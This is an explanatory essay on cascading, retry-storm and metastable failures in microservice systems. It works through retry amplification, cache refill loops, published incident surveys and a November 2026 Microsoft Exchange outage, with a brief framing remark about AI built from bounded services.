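# Cascading, retry-storm and metastable failures in microservice systems, and what they imply for AI built from bounded services

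## What is a microservice system, and what does splitting it up protect against?

A microservice system is a large online application built from many small programs instead of one big one. Each program, called a service, does one job, runs separately from the rest and receives its work from other programs over a network. An online shop might have one service for the shopping cart, one for payment and one for confirmation emails. Lewis and Fowler, in *Microservices* (2014), described the common features of the style and named Amazon, Netflix and the UK Government Digital Service among its pioneers.

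The older arrangement is the monolith, in which all the parts of the application sit in a single program. Changing any part means rebuilding and releasing the whole program. Splitting it up lets separate teams run separate services, and lets a busy service grow without the others. It should also contain faults, so that one in the email service does not affect payment.

Some writers on AI propose building advanced AI in a similar way, from bounded services that each perform a defined task with limited scope, resources and time. They claim that errors would then stay inside the service where they arise, and that the whole system would behave predictably.

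### One purchase, step by step

OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that makes monitoring tools, maintains a demonstration shop with a fairly typical layout. When a customer presses "buy", the order goes to the checkout service. According to OpenTelemetry's *Services*, checkout fetches the customer's cart from the cart service, prepares the order, and then coordinates payment, shipping and the email notification. A separate currency service converts the prices. One click therefore causes about half a dozen messages between programs.

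Each of those messages is a request. The program that sends it is the client and the program that answers it is the server, so checkout is a server to the shop's web page and a client to the payment service. A busy service usually runs as many identical copies, and engineers also call each copy a server. A load balancer shares incoming requests among the copies and checks on them with small test messages. Yanacek's *Using load shedding to avoid overload*, which draws on his time at Amazon, explains that a server that does not answer these messages promptly gets no new requests for a while. Failover means moving traffic from a failed or withdrawn part of a system to a working one, whether the part is one server or an entire data centre.

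If payment runs on ten servers and each can process 100 payments a second, its capacity is 1,000 payments a second. Real capacities are harder to state because some requests take more work than others. Google's *Handling Overload* reports that its engineers learned "the hard way" not to measure capacity in requests per second. *Metastable Failures in the Wild* (Huang, Magnusson and colleagues, 2022) uses abstract units of work instead. A system that can do 100 units a second can serve 100 requests that need one unit each, or 50 that need two, and it is overloaded when work arrives faster than it can do it. For simplicity, the shop's payments will all take the same amount of work.

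Servers typically do their work in threads, each of which handles one request at a time. A request that arrives when every thread is busy waits in a queue. Google's *Addressing Cascading Failures* gives an example in which a request takes 0.1 seconds to process and the queue holds ten requests per thread. The request at the back of a full queue waits one second and then takes 0.1 seconds to process. Its response time is eleven times the normal one, even though the server is working as fast as ever.

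An unanswered request also ties up memory, and often a thread, on the client's side. Clients therefore set a timeout, the longest they will wait for an answer. *Timeouts, retries, and backoff with jitter*, from Amazon's cloud division, AWS, describes choosing an acceptable rate of false alarms, say 0.1%, and setting the timeout at the point by which 99.9% of requests normally finish. When the time runs out, the client may send the request again, which is called a retry. This often works, because many failures are brief or affect only some requests, and a second attempt may well reach a healthy server.

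How busy a service is, therefore, is a poor guide to how well it is working. Yanacek distinguishes throughput, the number of requests per second that clients send to a server, from goodput, the number per second completed in time to be useful to the client. If 1,000 payment requests arrive each second and 600 get a correct answer before checkout's timeout, throughput is 1,000 and goodput is 600. The other 400 may have used just as much processing.

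### What a boundary stops

Splitting up a system protects most clearly against crashes. Each service runs in its own process (a running program with its own memory), so a bug that crashes the email service does not crash the payment service. In a monolith, the same bug could crash the whole shop.

A memory leak, where a program keeps claiming memory and never releases it, can be contained in a similar way. The software that manages the servers can give each copy of a service a memory limit and shut down any copy that exceeds it. The leaking service is still disrupted and may restart repeatedly, but it does not use up the memory that the payment service needs.

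Splitting a system into services also helps with faulty releases. Lewis and Fowler emphasize that a team can release one service without touching the others. If the release is faulty, the team can also restore the old version of that service alone. The protection is weaker than for crashes, because a new version can run without crashing and still break the services that call it, for instance by changing the format of its responses.

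Splitting a system into services does not by itself contain failures. Any call to another service can fail, and developers have to write code to handle the failure. If the email service is down, checkout could complete the order and send the confirmation later, or it could refuse the sale. The boundary between the two services is the same in either case. Lewis and Fowler list this extra work as a disadvantage compared with a monolith, and they cite Netflix, which deliberately knocks out services and even data centres during the working day to test whether its software copes.

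### What crosses it anyway

The shop's services have to communicate for it to work, and problems can spread between them through the same connections. Lewis and Fowler wrote in 2014 that if the components do not fit together cleanly, splitting an application only moves its complexity from inside the components to the connections between them, where it is less explicit and harder to control.

If a checkout service sends a payment service a request to charge a card and receives no reply before the timeout, it has no way to determine whether the charge went through. The payment service may have crashed before charging the card, or it may have charged the card and the reply was lost. AWS's *Challenges with distributed systems* treats this uncertainty as one of the basic difficulties of the field, since it is not always possible to know whether something failed. If the first attempt succeeded,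 a retry could charge the customer twice unless the payment service recognises the repeat and ignores it. Engineers have to design the operation to be idempotent, meaning that repeating it has no further effect. Calls between parts of a monolith rarely leave this kind of doubt.

Delay does more damage than one might expect, and Google's engineers give a worked example. A front end, the service that customers reach first, has ten servers with 100 threads each. It receives 1,000 requests a second, each taking a tenth of a second, so about 100 of its 1,000 threads are busy at a time. Then part of a database becomes unavailable and 5% of the requests never finish. The front end waits 100 seconds before giving up on each of them.

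Those 5% amount to 50 requests a second, and each holds a thread for 100 seconds, so they need

50 × 100 = 5,000 threads.

The healthy requests need another 95 threads, which brings the total to 5,095. The front end has only 1,000, so it can serve about 19.6% of its requests. The other 80.4% fail and customers get errors, although only one request in twenty had a real problem and no program crashed. If the database had returned an error at once, the front end could have dropped the requests that could not succeed and kept serving the rest.

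A slow component can be worse than one that has stopped. Helland, who has built database and transaction systems since the 1970s, argued in 2021 that traditional fault tolerance depends on detecting failed components and removing them. A component running at less than 1% of its normal speed may still pass its health checks and stay in service while work piles up behind it.

Load also crosses service boundaries, sometimes from a cause that looks unrelated. Google's engineers describe a front end that runs short of memory and so keeps fewer recent answers in its cache for reuse. It then sends more requests to the service behind it, which runs out of processing power. The limit on the front end's memory worked, but the shortage still overloaded the other service by increasing its traffic. They think it unlikely that anyone would work out the whole chain during an outage, especially when different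 teams own the two services.

A service can pass on wrong data without breaking down. Suppose the currency service returns yesterday's exchange rate. The answer arrives on time and in the right format, so checkout passes it on and payment charges the wrong amount. Timeouts and failover don't help, because nothing has timed out or failed. Lewis and Fowler describe a subtler version, in which two services define "customer" differently and use the same fields with slightly different meanings. Combining their data can then give a wrong result even when each service is correct by its own definitions.

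Health checks on the parts are limited evidence that the whole system works. Drawing on write-ups of major incidents, Hochstein (2026) notes in *Omnipresent availability risks in cloud software* that every internal subsystem can report healthy while customers cannot use the site, for example because a network fault keeps them from reaching it.

### From a broken server to an outage that outlasts its cause

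Engineers have different names for several kinds of failure, which need different remedies. The payment service can serve as an example of them all. Its ten servers can together process 1,000 payments a second, and on a normal day they receive 800 a second.

A component fault is a failure of one part. Suppose one of ten payment servers crashes. The load balancer divides its work among the other nine, and each now handles about 89 payments a second, which is below its limit of 100, so customers notice little or nothing.

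An ordinary overload happens when a system receives more work than it can do, and it ends when the extra work stops. For example, a sale might bring 1,200 payments a second to ten healthy servers that can process only 1,000. The servers turn away the other 200, and when the sale ends and demand drops back to 800, they can process every payment again.

A cascading failure spreads because each failed part makes the next more likely to fail. Suppose the sale brings only 950 payments a second, but an overloaded payment server crashes instead of turning work away. Ten servers can manage 95 each. If one crashes for an unrelated reason, as before, the remaining nine face almost 106 each. Another crashes, the remaining eight face almost 119 each, and soon the rest crash too. The first crash would be harmless on a normal day, and it spreads here only because the shop is busier and its servers crash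 when overloaded.

A retry storm is an overload that retries cause or prolong. In the earlier sale example, customers make 1,200 payments a second and the payment servers reject the 200 they cannot handle. If checkout retries every failed payment, those 200 join the next second's 1,200. The payment service then receives 1,400 requests and must reject 400, although customer demand has not changed.

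A metastable failure is a degraded state that the system's own behaviour sustains after the trigger has gone. The trigger is the temporary event that started the failure, here the sale. Suppose checkout makes up to four attempts at each payment, and the payment servers have long queues and spend their time on requests that have already timed out. When the sale ends, customers go back to making 800 payments a second. At four attempts each, that is 3,200 requests a second, more than three times what the service can process, and hardly any finish in time. Goodput stays close to zero, even though the shop handled the same demand easily that morning. Haeberlen (2025), in *Modeling Metastability*, uses the same criterion to distinguish this from a traditional overload, where throughput recovers once the shock has passed.

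A single outage can fit all three categories, because "cascading" describes how a failure spreads, "retry storm" describes where the extra load comes from, and "metastable" means that the failure persists. Huang and colleagues point out that practitioners had long used "cascading failure" and "retry storm", among other labels, for particular cases of metastable failure. Bronson and colleagues proposed the common framework in *Metastable failures in distributed systems* (2021). Brooker (2021) welcomed the paper but thought it overstated its novelty, since people in control engineering, health care and operations research already knew such problems well.

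*Analyzing Metastable Failures* (Isaacs, Alvaro and colleagues, 2025) treats metastable failures as a rare class in cloud systems, where timeouts, retries and similar mechanisms handle the vast majority of failures. When a single payment server crashes, for example, people outside the company usually don't hear about it.

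## How do retries multiply the load on a struggling service?

A retry usually helps the client that sends it. Suppose 1% of the checkout service's calls to the payment service fail at random, because a connection drops or a server is restarting. If checkout retries each failed call once, only one call in ten thousand fails both times, and the payment service receives just 1% more requests. AWS builds automatic retries into the software it gives developers for calling its services.

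Retrying is worth the extra load only when failures are rare and unrelated to how busy the server is. AWS calls retries "selfish" because a client that retries takes more of the server's time to improve its own chance of success. One client doing this makes no difference. But when a server fails because it is overloaded, all its clients retry at once, and their extra requests add to the overload.

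### Counting the attempts

Let p be the chance that an attempt fails, and n the largest number of attempts a client will make. The client always makes the first attempt. It makes a second only if the first failed, which has chance p, and a third only if both failed, which has chance p². The average number of attempts per request is therefore

1 + p + p² + … + p^(n−1) = (1 − p^n) / (1 − p).

With p = 0.5 and n = 4, the sum is 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + 0.125 = 1.875, so the traffic nearly doubles. *Retry Amplification in Distributed Systems* (Mehan and Saluja, 2026) gives the same figure, though it counts three retries where this formula counts four attempts. If every attempt fails, the sum on the left is n.

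For a client that makes up to four attempts, the formula gives:

| Chance that an attempt fails | Average attempts per request | Requests that fail all four times |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.01 | 1 in 100 million |
| 10% | 1.11 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 50% | 1.875 | 1 in 16 |
| 90% | 3.44 | about 2 in 3 |
| 100% | 4 | all |

When failures are rare, retries remove almost all of them with very little extra traffic, but if every attempt fails, retries quadruple the traffic without making any request succeed.

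The formula treats p as fixed, but it changes in practice. Mehan and Saluja point out that a pause before each retry may give a brief fault time to clear, which lowers p, and that each wave of retries makes an overloaded service more likely to fail, which raises p.

### When the load causes the failures

In the sale example, customers submit 1,200 payments a second and the servers can process 1,000. Checkout tries each payment up to four times. We assume for now that rejecting a request takes no server capacity. Retries increase the load at first, but it then stops rising because checkout gives up on a payment after the fourth failure.

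To find where it settles, call the total load L. The servers complete 1,000 requests a second whatever happens, so L × (1 − p) = 1,000. The load is also the 1,200 payments times the average number of attempts, so L = 1,200 × (1 − p⁴) / (1 − p). Putting the two together gives

1,200 × (1 − p⁴) = 1,000,

so p⁴ is one sixth, p is about 0.64 and L is about 2,770. Demand only 20% above capacity has turned into traffic of nearly three times capacity. Tavori, Bremler-Barr and colleagues (2025), in *RetryGuard*, derive the general form, in which p is the nth root of 1 − capacity/demand.

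The extra traffic doesn't get any more payments through. Of 1,200 payments, 1,000 (five sixths) succeed, exactly as many as if checkout had never retried. But if one client stops retrying while the others continue, its chance of success falls from 83% with four attempts to about 36% with one. If nobody retried, every client would have an 83% chance with a single attempt.

A much smaller excess, of just 1%, can have a similar effect. Google's engineers describe a server that rejects everything above 10,000 requests a second and receives 10,100 from a client that tries each request up to ten times. Retries raise the load to 10,200, then 10,300, and so on. By the formula of Tavori and colleagues, the load would keep growing until it reached around 27,000. The server might crash before then, since Google's engineers warn that the growing load can use up its memory and processing power.

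Tavori and colleagues also tested retries on a real AWS application in which one program wrote to a database. They raised the traffic faster than the database could add capacity, so it temporarily answered some requests with an error. They compared four ways of controlling retries, which averaged between 0.05 and 2.09 retries per request. The share of requests rejected stayed between 18.8% and 19.8%, but the bill was about ten times higher with the most retries than with the fewest. This was partly because AWS charges more for a program that runs longer, and this one kept running while it waited to retry.

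### Four times four times four

In a system with several layers of services, each layer may retry the one below. Google's chapter on cascading failures describes an overloaded database with three layers above it: a backend service, a front end and the code in the customer's browser. Each layer makes up to four attempts.

The backend tries the database four times and then reports a failure to the front end. To the front end this is a single failure, so it asks again, and the backend begins another four attempts. After the front end has asked four times, the database has received 16 requests. The browser then repeats the whole process up to four times, for a total of

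4 × 4 × 4 = 64

requests from one click. AWS gives an example with five layers and three tries at each, where the load on the database rises 243 times. People retry as well. Google's engineers note that someone whose search is slow has probably given up and refreshed the page, and one refresh in the three-layer case could turn 64 requests into 128.

Each team chose four for its own service, which looks modest, and probably nobody chose the resulting 64. Mehan and Saluja searched 200 popular open-source Python projects and found retry code in 23, none of which coordinated retries with other services. Where the code stated a number of retries, 44% of the settings allowed more than five. The sample is small and the search missed a good deal of retry code, but the results suggest that developers usually set these numbers one call at a time.

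The 64 requests are a maximum, and a moderate failure produces far fewer. If only the database is failing, the first successful attempt ends all the retries, so the three layers together behave like one client with 64 attempts. The average number of requests is then (1 − p^64) / (1 − p), where p is the probability that an attempt fails. When half the attempts fail, the average is 2, barely more than the 1.875 from a single layer. It rises to 10 at a 90% failure rate and 47 at 99%, so the extra layers add a lot of load when the database has almost stopped working.

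When several services fail at once, Mehan and Saluja multiply the single-layer figure across the failing layers. For three services that each fail 60% of their requests, this gives up to 10.3 times the normal load. In their simulation of such a failure in a chain of five services, however, the load rose to only 1.34 times normal. The services turned away excess requests when their queues filled up, and pauses between attempts spread the retries over time.

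Even so, retries reduced the share of requests that succeeded from 55.4% to 41.5%. These figures come from a simulation of a single chain, so the exact numbers may not carry over to a real system. In the AWS test, by contrast, the extra retries added expense and delay but hardly reduced the number of successful requests. The harm from retries depends heavily on how much of the server's capacity a failed attempt uses. In the simulation, attempts used up processing time before they failed, and retries took places in the queue that new requests could have had.

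### An overload that ought to end

In the slides for a 2022 talk on metastable failures, Huang and colleagues describe a service that can process 1,000 requests a second and receives 700. Background work on the same machines then cuts its capacity to 600, so it can't keep up. Clients begin to retry, and the load climbs to 1,400 requests a second, the total if clients send each of the 700 requests twice. When the background work stops, capacity returns to 1,000, but the load stays at 1,400 and the service remains overloaded.

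The 1,400 requests exceed the service's capacity of 1,000, but only 700 of them are new. Why does the service not catch up?

If the service could reject requests without using any capacity, its load would return to normal. Suppose it can answer 1,000 requests per second, 700 new ones arrive each second, and clients retry one second after each rejection. In the first second after the recovery, 1,400 requests arrive and the service rejects 400. In the next second, those 400 return along with 700 new ones, and it rejects 100 of the 1,100. In the third second, 800 arrive and it answers them all, so the load is back to 700 by the fourth.

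The formula for the sale gives the same result. When demand is below capacity, 1 − capacity/demand is negative, so no failure rate can satisfy the equation. Retries alone cannot keep a service overloaded if it can handle the original demand and uses no capacity to reject requests.

### Work for clients that have gone

The overload in the slides can last because the service uses capacity on answers that its clients have stopped waiting for. Suppose it can handle 1,000 requests per second, its clients wait one second for a reply, and the slowdown has left 3,000 requests in the queue. A new request now waits three seconds. Its client gives up after one second and sends a second copy, which joins the back of the queue. The service eventually does the full work of answering both copies, but the client has given up on each by the time its answer arrives.

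Brooker describes a system in this condition as up but down. Its throughput looks excellent but its goodput is zero, and it can stay that way indefinitely unless something external disturbs it.

The waste can also spread down a chain of services. In another of Google's examples, service A gives service B ten seconds to answer. B is busy and takes eight seconds to start, then sends service C a request with a new 20-second deadline. C gets to the request five seconds later. By then 13 seconds have passed and A has given up, but C still does the work because its own deadline is 15 seconds away.

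In the worst case, every attempt times out but takes the server as much work as a successful one. Each request then leads to n attempts, so the server receives n times the original load. If that exceeds its capacity, the queue cannot shrink, waits stay longer than the timeout, and the next attempts also time out, so the overload persists. If it is below capacity, the queue shrinks until some answers arrive in time and clients stop retrying.

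In the slides, two attempts at each of 700 requests make 1,400, which is above 1,000. If customers had been sending 450 requests a second, two attempts each would have made 900, and the service would have recovered. With four attempts per payment, the shop's payment service is safe from this overload from retries only below 250 payments a second, and it normally receives 800 a second.

Huang and colleagues prove a more general version of this rule. If a system's normal load is below its capacity divided by the greatest possible amplification, no temporary trigger can leave it stuck in overload. Allowing two retries per request can triple the work, so the safe load is a third of capacity. With no limit on retries, there is no safe load. A system above the safe load can still run well for years, because only a serious enough trigger will push it into overload.

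Researchers reproduced the effect with a MongoDB database running on three servers. The client completed about 6,200 operations a second, waited up to three seconds for each answer and retried up to four times. The researchers cut the main server's processing power by 80% for ten seconds. Attempts rose to about 20,000 a second while successful operations fell to about 600 a second, and the database had still not recovered when the run ended after 500 seconds. With a first attempt and four retries for every operation, the load could have reached 31,000 requests a second, so the database collapsed well below the worst-case load.

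Retries can leave a struggling service little spare capacity for recovery. *Formal Analysis of Metastable Failures in Software Systems* (Alvaro, Isaacs and colleagues, 2025) simulates a server that can process 10 requests a second and receives 9.5. Clients time out after nine seconds and retry three times. A spike to 20 requests a second fills the queue to about 100 requests, so requests wait about ten seconds, just past the timeout. In the simulation, the queue was still full 600 seconds after the spike ended. Without retries, the server would reduce the backlog by half a request a second and clear it in about 200 seconds.

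A system that fails the worst-case n × load test can get stuck, but it may also recover. When Alvaro and colleagues reduced the incoming requests in the same example to 8 a second, the server recovered quickly, even though four attempts at each request would make 32 a second, far above its capacity of 10. Some attempts must have received answers in time.

A real server does some work to reject a request, but less than it would do to serve it. Google's engineers say that rejecting a request for a simple value from memory takes almost as much work as answering it, so a server can become overloaded while spending most of its processing power on rejections. If rejecting a request takes a fraction c of the work of serving it, the server can stall completely once c × n × load exceeds its capacity. The payment service faces 3,200 attempts a second when everything fails. If a rejection took a third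 of the work of a payment, rejecting them all would take as much work as about 1,067 payments a second, which is more than the service can handle. If it took a tenth, rejecting them all would take as much work as 320 payments a second, leaving capacity to process payments and recover.

Google's engineers say that their overloaded server may not recover when demand drops from 10,100 requests a second to 9,000, depending on how much work each failed request creates. Huang and colleagues found that retries helped sustain the overload in 11 of the 21 metastable failures they identified in public incident reports. In one of these, at the music service Spotify, requests that timed out also caused the software to write extra debugging logs, which added to the load.

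## Why does a system stay down after the original problem has gone?

Like retries, a cache that has lost its contents can keep a system overloaded after the original problem has gone. So can garbage collection, the routine that clears unused data from a program's memory. *Metastable failures in distributed systems*, by Bronson and colleagues, describes such failures in a single framework, using simplified versions of outages at Facebook.

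In this framework, a system is stable when its load is low enough for it to recover from any temporary overload. It is vulnerable when it works normally but a large enough trigger could leave it stuck. A stuck system is in a metastable failure, and the feedback loop that keeps it there is called the sustaining effect.

With four attempts at each payment, the shop's payment service is safe only below 250 payments a second. It receives 800 on an ordinary day, which puts it in the vulnerable state. When it stays down after the sale, the only differences from that morning are the backlog and the retries, so an engineer who looks for a broken part may not find one.

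Bronson and colleagues regard the feedback loop, rather than the trigger, as the root cause of such a failure, because many triggers can lead to the same stuck state. In *Metastability and Distributed Systems*, Brooker calls this view uncontroversial but important. If the shop responded to its outage by banning big sales, a crash of three payment servers could still cause the same outage.

### Why operators accept the risk

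Staying in the stable state is expensive. To handle 800 payments a second there, the shop would need capacity for more than 3,200, which means at least 33 servers instead of ten. Most of that capacity would be unused on a normal day. Huang and colleagues agree with the 2021 paper that operators choose to run in the vulnerable state all the time because it is much more efficient.

Operators can also push a system further into the vulnerable state without meaning to. Brooker gives the example of a team that reviews its error rate every week. Adding retries lowers the rate, so the team concludes that the system has improved. But the added retries can also turn a small outage into a retry storm, and the team can't see that risk in the weekly error rate until a storm happens.

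Even a team that knows about the danger has trouble measuring it. Huang and colleagues say that engineers cannot predict how a large system will behave if its load rises or a service it depends on slows down, so their choice of how vulnerable a state to run it in is "a best guess".

### A cache that cannot refill

A cache keeps copies of answers in fast memory so that an application does not have to fetch them from the database every time. In an example from Huang and colleagues, a database can answer 300 queries a second. The cache in front of it has a hit rate of 90%, meaning it answers nine requests in ten. The database handles only the remaining tenth, so the application can serve 3,000 requests a second.

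If the cache loses its contents, all 3,000 requests go to a database that can answer 300. A smaller loss can be enough to cause trouble. With L requests a second and a hit rate of h, the database receives L × (1 − h) queries a second. To keep that at or below 300, the hit rate must be at least

1 − 300/L.

| Requests per second | Queries reaching the database at a 90% hit rate | Lowest hit rate at which the database keeps up |
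|---|---|---|
| 300 | 30 | 0% |
| 600 | 60 | 50% |
| 1,000 | 100 | 70% |
| 2,000 | 200 | 85% |
| 3,000 | 300 | 90% |

At 3,000 requests a second, any fall in the cache hit rate below 90% overloads the database. At 89%, for example, it receives 330 queries a second but can handle only 300. Below 300 requests a second, the system is stable because the database could handle every request without the cache. Between those two loads, the system is vulnerable, and the more traffic it carries, the smaller the fall in the hit rate that will overload it.

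An empty cache refills only as fast as the database returns useful answers. In a common arrangement called a look-aside cache, the application checks the cache first. If the answer is missing, the application asks the database and puts the result in the cache. If the database returned 300 useful answers a second, the most popular items would soon be back in the cache and the hit rate would climb.

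But 3,000 queries arrive each second and the database completes 300, so its queue grows by 2,700 a second. Suppose the application waits one second for an answer. After about a ninth of a second the queue holds 300 queries, and every new query will wait longer than the application allows. The application gives up on each one and has nothing to put in the cache. The database keeps answering 300 queries a second in order of arrival, but every answer is late. The cache servers may be working perfectly by now, but they are empty, so the hit rate stays at zero and the 3,000 queries a second keep coming even if nobody retries.

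Facebook (2010) described an even worse loop more than ten years before the framework. When its clients found an invalid value in the cache, they all queried a cluster of databases to correct it, sending hundreds of thousands of queries a second. When a query failed, the client treated the error as another invalid value and deleted that entry from the cache too, so the overload was emptying the cache. The queries continued after the original problem was corrected, and engineers had to turn off the whole site before the databases could recover.

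*Slack's Incident on 2-22-22* (Nolan, 2022) describes a similar failure at the messaging company Slack, where Nolan led the response. Engineers were upgrading a program that records which servers are available, restarting it on one machine after another. Whenever it restarted on a cache server, that server briefly dropped off the list, and a controller called Mcrib replaced it with an empty one. Two earlier rounds of the upgrade, each covering a quarter of the machines, had caused no trouble. The third coincided with the day's peak traffic, and the falling cache hit rate overloaded a database.

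One inefficient query made the overload much worse. When people opened Slack, the app fetched the members of their group conversations. The database split this information by user into many parts, so a single missing cache entry meant querying every part. Most of these queries timed out, so the cache could not fill.

The engineers had paused the restarts early on, before suspecting that they were causing the problem, but the pause made no difference. Limiting how many people could open Slack did help. It kept the service usable for those already connected and let more queries finish. The engineers first relaxed the limit too much, and the failures rose again. They rewrote the query to fetch only the missing data, then raised the limit in small steps until the service was back to normal.

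Mcrib worked correctly throughout. It detected and replaced missing cache servers faster than the previous system did, so more empty servers came into use. Nolan calls it "objectively a better system", but concludes that its efficiency made the outage more severe.

### What the incident reports contain

Bronson and colleagues said such failures were common but gave no figures. Huang and colleagues therefore searched more than 600 public incident reports from the large cloud providers and smaller companies. They looked for incidents with a temporary trigger, a process that multiplied the work or kept performance down, and a recovery that required engineers to cut the load. They found 21 metastable failures, including four each at AWS, Google and Microsoft's Azure. A case from inside Twitter brought the total to 22, at 11 organisations.

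At least 4 of the 15 major outages at AWS in a decade were metastable failures. One, in December 2021, lasted more than nine hours and disrupted airlines, payment systems and home appliances.

The survey lists a duration for 18 of the 21 publicly reported failures. The shortest lasted about ten minutes and the longest, at IBM, just over three days. Half lasted more than five and a half hours.

About 45% of the triggers were engineers' errors, such as faulty configurations or code, or bugs that nobody had noticed. Around 35% of the incidents involved a load spike, and 45% had more than one trigger. At Azure in 2021, for example, engineers rushed out faulty code on the Friday before a long holiday weekend. It made background tasks use more processing power, but nobody noticed, perhaps because traffic was low. When the usual traffic returned after the weekend, the system could no longer handle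 it.

Retries were the most common sustaining effect. Others included resource-intensive error handling and programs competing for access to the same data. In more than half of the cases, engineers cut the load directly by limiting or dropping requests. Some restarted servers, which empties their queues.

Huang and colleagues also found that engineers who misunderstood a failure could make the next one worse. In 2014 a power loss disrupted SimpleDB, an AWS database whose storage servers had to check in regularly with a locking service. The locking service became overloaded, and the storage servers timed out, retried several times and then stopped serving customers. The engineers decided that the servers had given up too soon and should keep retrying, which would strengthen the feedback loop. About a year later, storage servers in DynamoDB, another AWS database, also kept retrying, and a metastable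 failure followed. Because the databases were different, the 2014 decision may not have caused the second outage.

In 2013, extra debugging logs worsened an outage at Spotify. Engineers had added the logging after an earlier outage to find out where the retries came from.

The survey is good evidence that these failures happen at many companies, but it cannot show how often they happen. Companies write public reports mainly about serious incidents. AWS commits to publishing a summary when a problem has "broad and significant customer impact". A failure that persists for hours is more likely to reach that threshold than one that clears up in a minute, so metastable failures probably make up a larger share of published reports than of all failures. This is consistent with Alvaro and colleagues' view that metastable failures are rare but surprisingly common among widely reported outages. The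 Twitter failure never became a public outage and is known only because some of the researchers worked there.

The classification also depends on judgement. Many reports gave few details, and Huang and colleagues mark several cases as only plausible. One of the 21, a ten-minute incident in a database running at 10% to 30% of its capacity, does not seem to meet their definition, since the database recovered when the trigger ended. Other cases may have been missed because their reports had too little detail. With only 21 incidents, reclassifying one would change any of the percentages by about five points.

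### Four combinations and three experiments

The 2021 framework mostly concerned failures that began with extra load and continued because of extra load. In the incident reports, Huang and colleagues found that lost capacity could play either part. A faulty release can slow the servers down while demand stays the same, and a feedback loop can keep them slow. This gives four combinations:

| What starts the overload | What sustains it | Example |
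|---|---|---|
| More load | More load | A surge of requests at Spotify, then retries |
| Less capacity | More load | A database server slows down, and its clients retry |
| More load | Less capacity | A long queue at Twitter, and memory clean-up that slows the servers |
| Less capacity | Less capacity | A cache loses its contents and cannot refill |

The Twitter case involved garbage collection, a routine that searches a program's memory and removes data the program no longer needs. Garbage collection uses processing power and can pause the program. During a planned load test on a busy day, the queue in a core service suddenly grew. More waiting requests meant more data in memory, so garbage collection took longer. That slowed the requests, so the queue grew further.

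Engineers had run this service for several years, with regular stress tests and constant monitoring. They began cutting the load 83 minutes into the test and cut it again at 106 minutes. The load was then more than 20% lower than shortly before the peak, but the queue was over 50% longer and the share of successful requests was still falling. The service recovered only after they restarted it.

Measurements from a live service could show that long queues and slow garbage collection occurred together, but not that one caused the other, so Huang and colleagues built a small program to reproduce the loop between them. They froze it for a few seconds at a time, so that a backlog of requests arrived at once when it resumed. At high request rates, a short freeze was enough to leave the program stuck, while at low rates it usually recovered. More memory let it survive longer freezes, but it could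 still get stuck.

Their experiment with a MongoDB database also showed that a small difference in a brief disturbance can determine whether a system recovers. The database collapsed and did not recover when they cut its main server's processing power by 80% for ten seconds, but it recovered when they cut the power by 78% instead or shortened the 80% cut to nine seconds. It also survived the full ten seconds at 80% when they reduced the normal load from about 6,200 operations a second to 4,200.

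Bronson and colleagues treated a system as either vulnerable or not. Huang and colleagues treat vulnerability as a matter of degree, which depends on the size and length of the trigger as well as on the load. In their model, the feedback loop takes time to build up. The system will recover if, when the trigger ends, the loop has multiplied the load by less than

capacity / normal load.

For the payment service, this ratio is 1,000 / 800 = 1.25. If engineers end the trigger before retries increase the load by a quarter, they can expect the service to recover. After that, ending the trigger may not be enough.

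Sometimes the overload also prevents the trigger from ending. In one incident involving Cassandra, an open-source database, engineers restarted its servers one at a time for maintenance. A restarted server needed help from the others to catch up on the data it had missed. But they were also carrying its share of the traffic and were too overloaded to help it quickly, so capacity stayed low.

Huang and colleagues connected a web application to a database of 34.6 million entries and deleted the most popular items from its cache. At low request rates, the system recovered even when they emptied the cache. As the rate rose, smaller and smaller losses were enough to prevent recovery. Raising the timeout from one second to two let the system recover from larger losses, because more slow answers arrived in time to be cached. However, a longer timeout also means that clients take longer to notice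 when a request has really failed.

At the same request rate, a system with a cache hit rate of about 95% recovered more easily than one with about 80%, because a few very popular items made up more of its traffic and were soon cached again. But the higher hit rate also let the system run at much higher request rates, where it was vulnerable.

The researchers counted any system that was still down after an hour as a metastable failure. They expected a cache to recover eventually if queries had any chance of succeeding. Some of these failures might therefore have ended without help, though that hardly matters to a company whose site is down.

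### An old problem with a new name

Brooker, the AWS engineer who objected that other fields already knew about such problems, had described part of this one in a 2019 talk, calling it "bistability". He says AWS had put a lot of work into it over the previous decade, usually using other terms. He also found the paper's remarks about organisations familiar from the work of Jens Rasmussen, a safety researcher who described how economic pressure pushes systems towards the limit of acceptable performance.

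He is probably right that the idea was not new, since Facebook's engineers were already writing about a feedback loop in 2010. But engineers can understand one such loop and miss the next, as Spotify's did when they responded to a retry storm by making failed requests use more resources. Bronson and colleagues gave a general description that covers retries, caches and slow error handling, so engineers know to look for the loop before choosing a repair. Nolan used it in her account of the Slack outage to explain why pausing the restarts had not been enough.

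The framework is less useful before a failure. Bronson and colleagues describe metastable failures as much easier to explain in hindsight than to predict, and they leave open how to build systems that withstand metastable failures nobody has seen yet. Brooker thinks the difficulty comes partly from computing courses being built around algorithms and discrete mathematics. He suspects that engineers could avoid these failures much more easily if their training had started with the mathematics of control systems.

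## How did moving traffic off failed servers spread the Microsoft outage of November 2026?

Failover works only while the remaining servers have room for the extra traffic, and every failure leaves less room.

Suppose ten servers, each able to carry 100 units of load, share a total load of 850, or 85 each. If one fails, the other nine carry about 94 each, which they can handle. If a second fails, the remaining eight would have to carry about 106 each, which is too much. If overloaded servers stop working, the rest soon fail too, as the shop's payment servers did.

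With N servers of capacity c and a total load of L, the system can survive k failures only if

L / (N − k) ≤ c.

In the example, the fleet can lose one server but not two. A bigger fleet at 85% load can lose more servers, but it too is overloaded once it loses more than 15% of its capacity. Unlike a retry storm, this kind of collapse needs no extra requests, and the total load in the example stays at 850.

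Engineers can also be wrong about c. Suppose a hidden fault makes each server freeze above 90 units instead of 100. All ten run normally at 85, so nobody notices the fault. Then one fails, and the other nine receive about 94 each and freeze, even though the engineers expected the system to survive one failure.

Microsoft was in a similar position on 12 November 2026.

### A defect in every server

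The outage affected Microsoft 365, the company's package of office services, and above all its email service, Exchange Online. *The Great Exchange Online Outage of November 2026* (Redmond, 2026) gives the official duration as 23 hours and 50 minutes, though Redmond's own email began to arrive again after nearly 18 hours. *Microsoft Outage Exposes Concentration Risks in Digital Infrastructure* (Kehoe, 2026) reports more than 7.7 million user complaints in 60 hours on the outage-reporting site Downdetector. Some British hospitals rescheduled procedures, and Japan's Digital Agency could not receive email. The AI companies OpenAI and Anthropic also saw errors in their tools for reading Microsoft email, according to IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Apologises for Massive Global Outage and Reveals Three Factors*.

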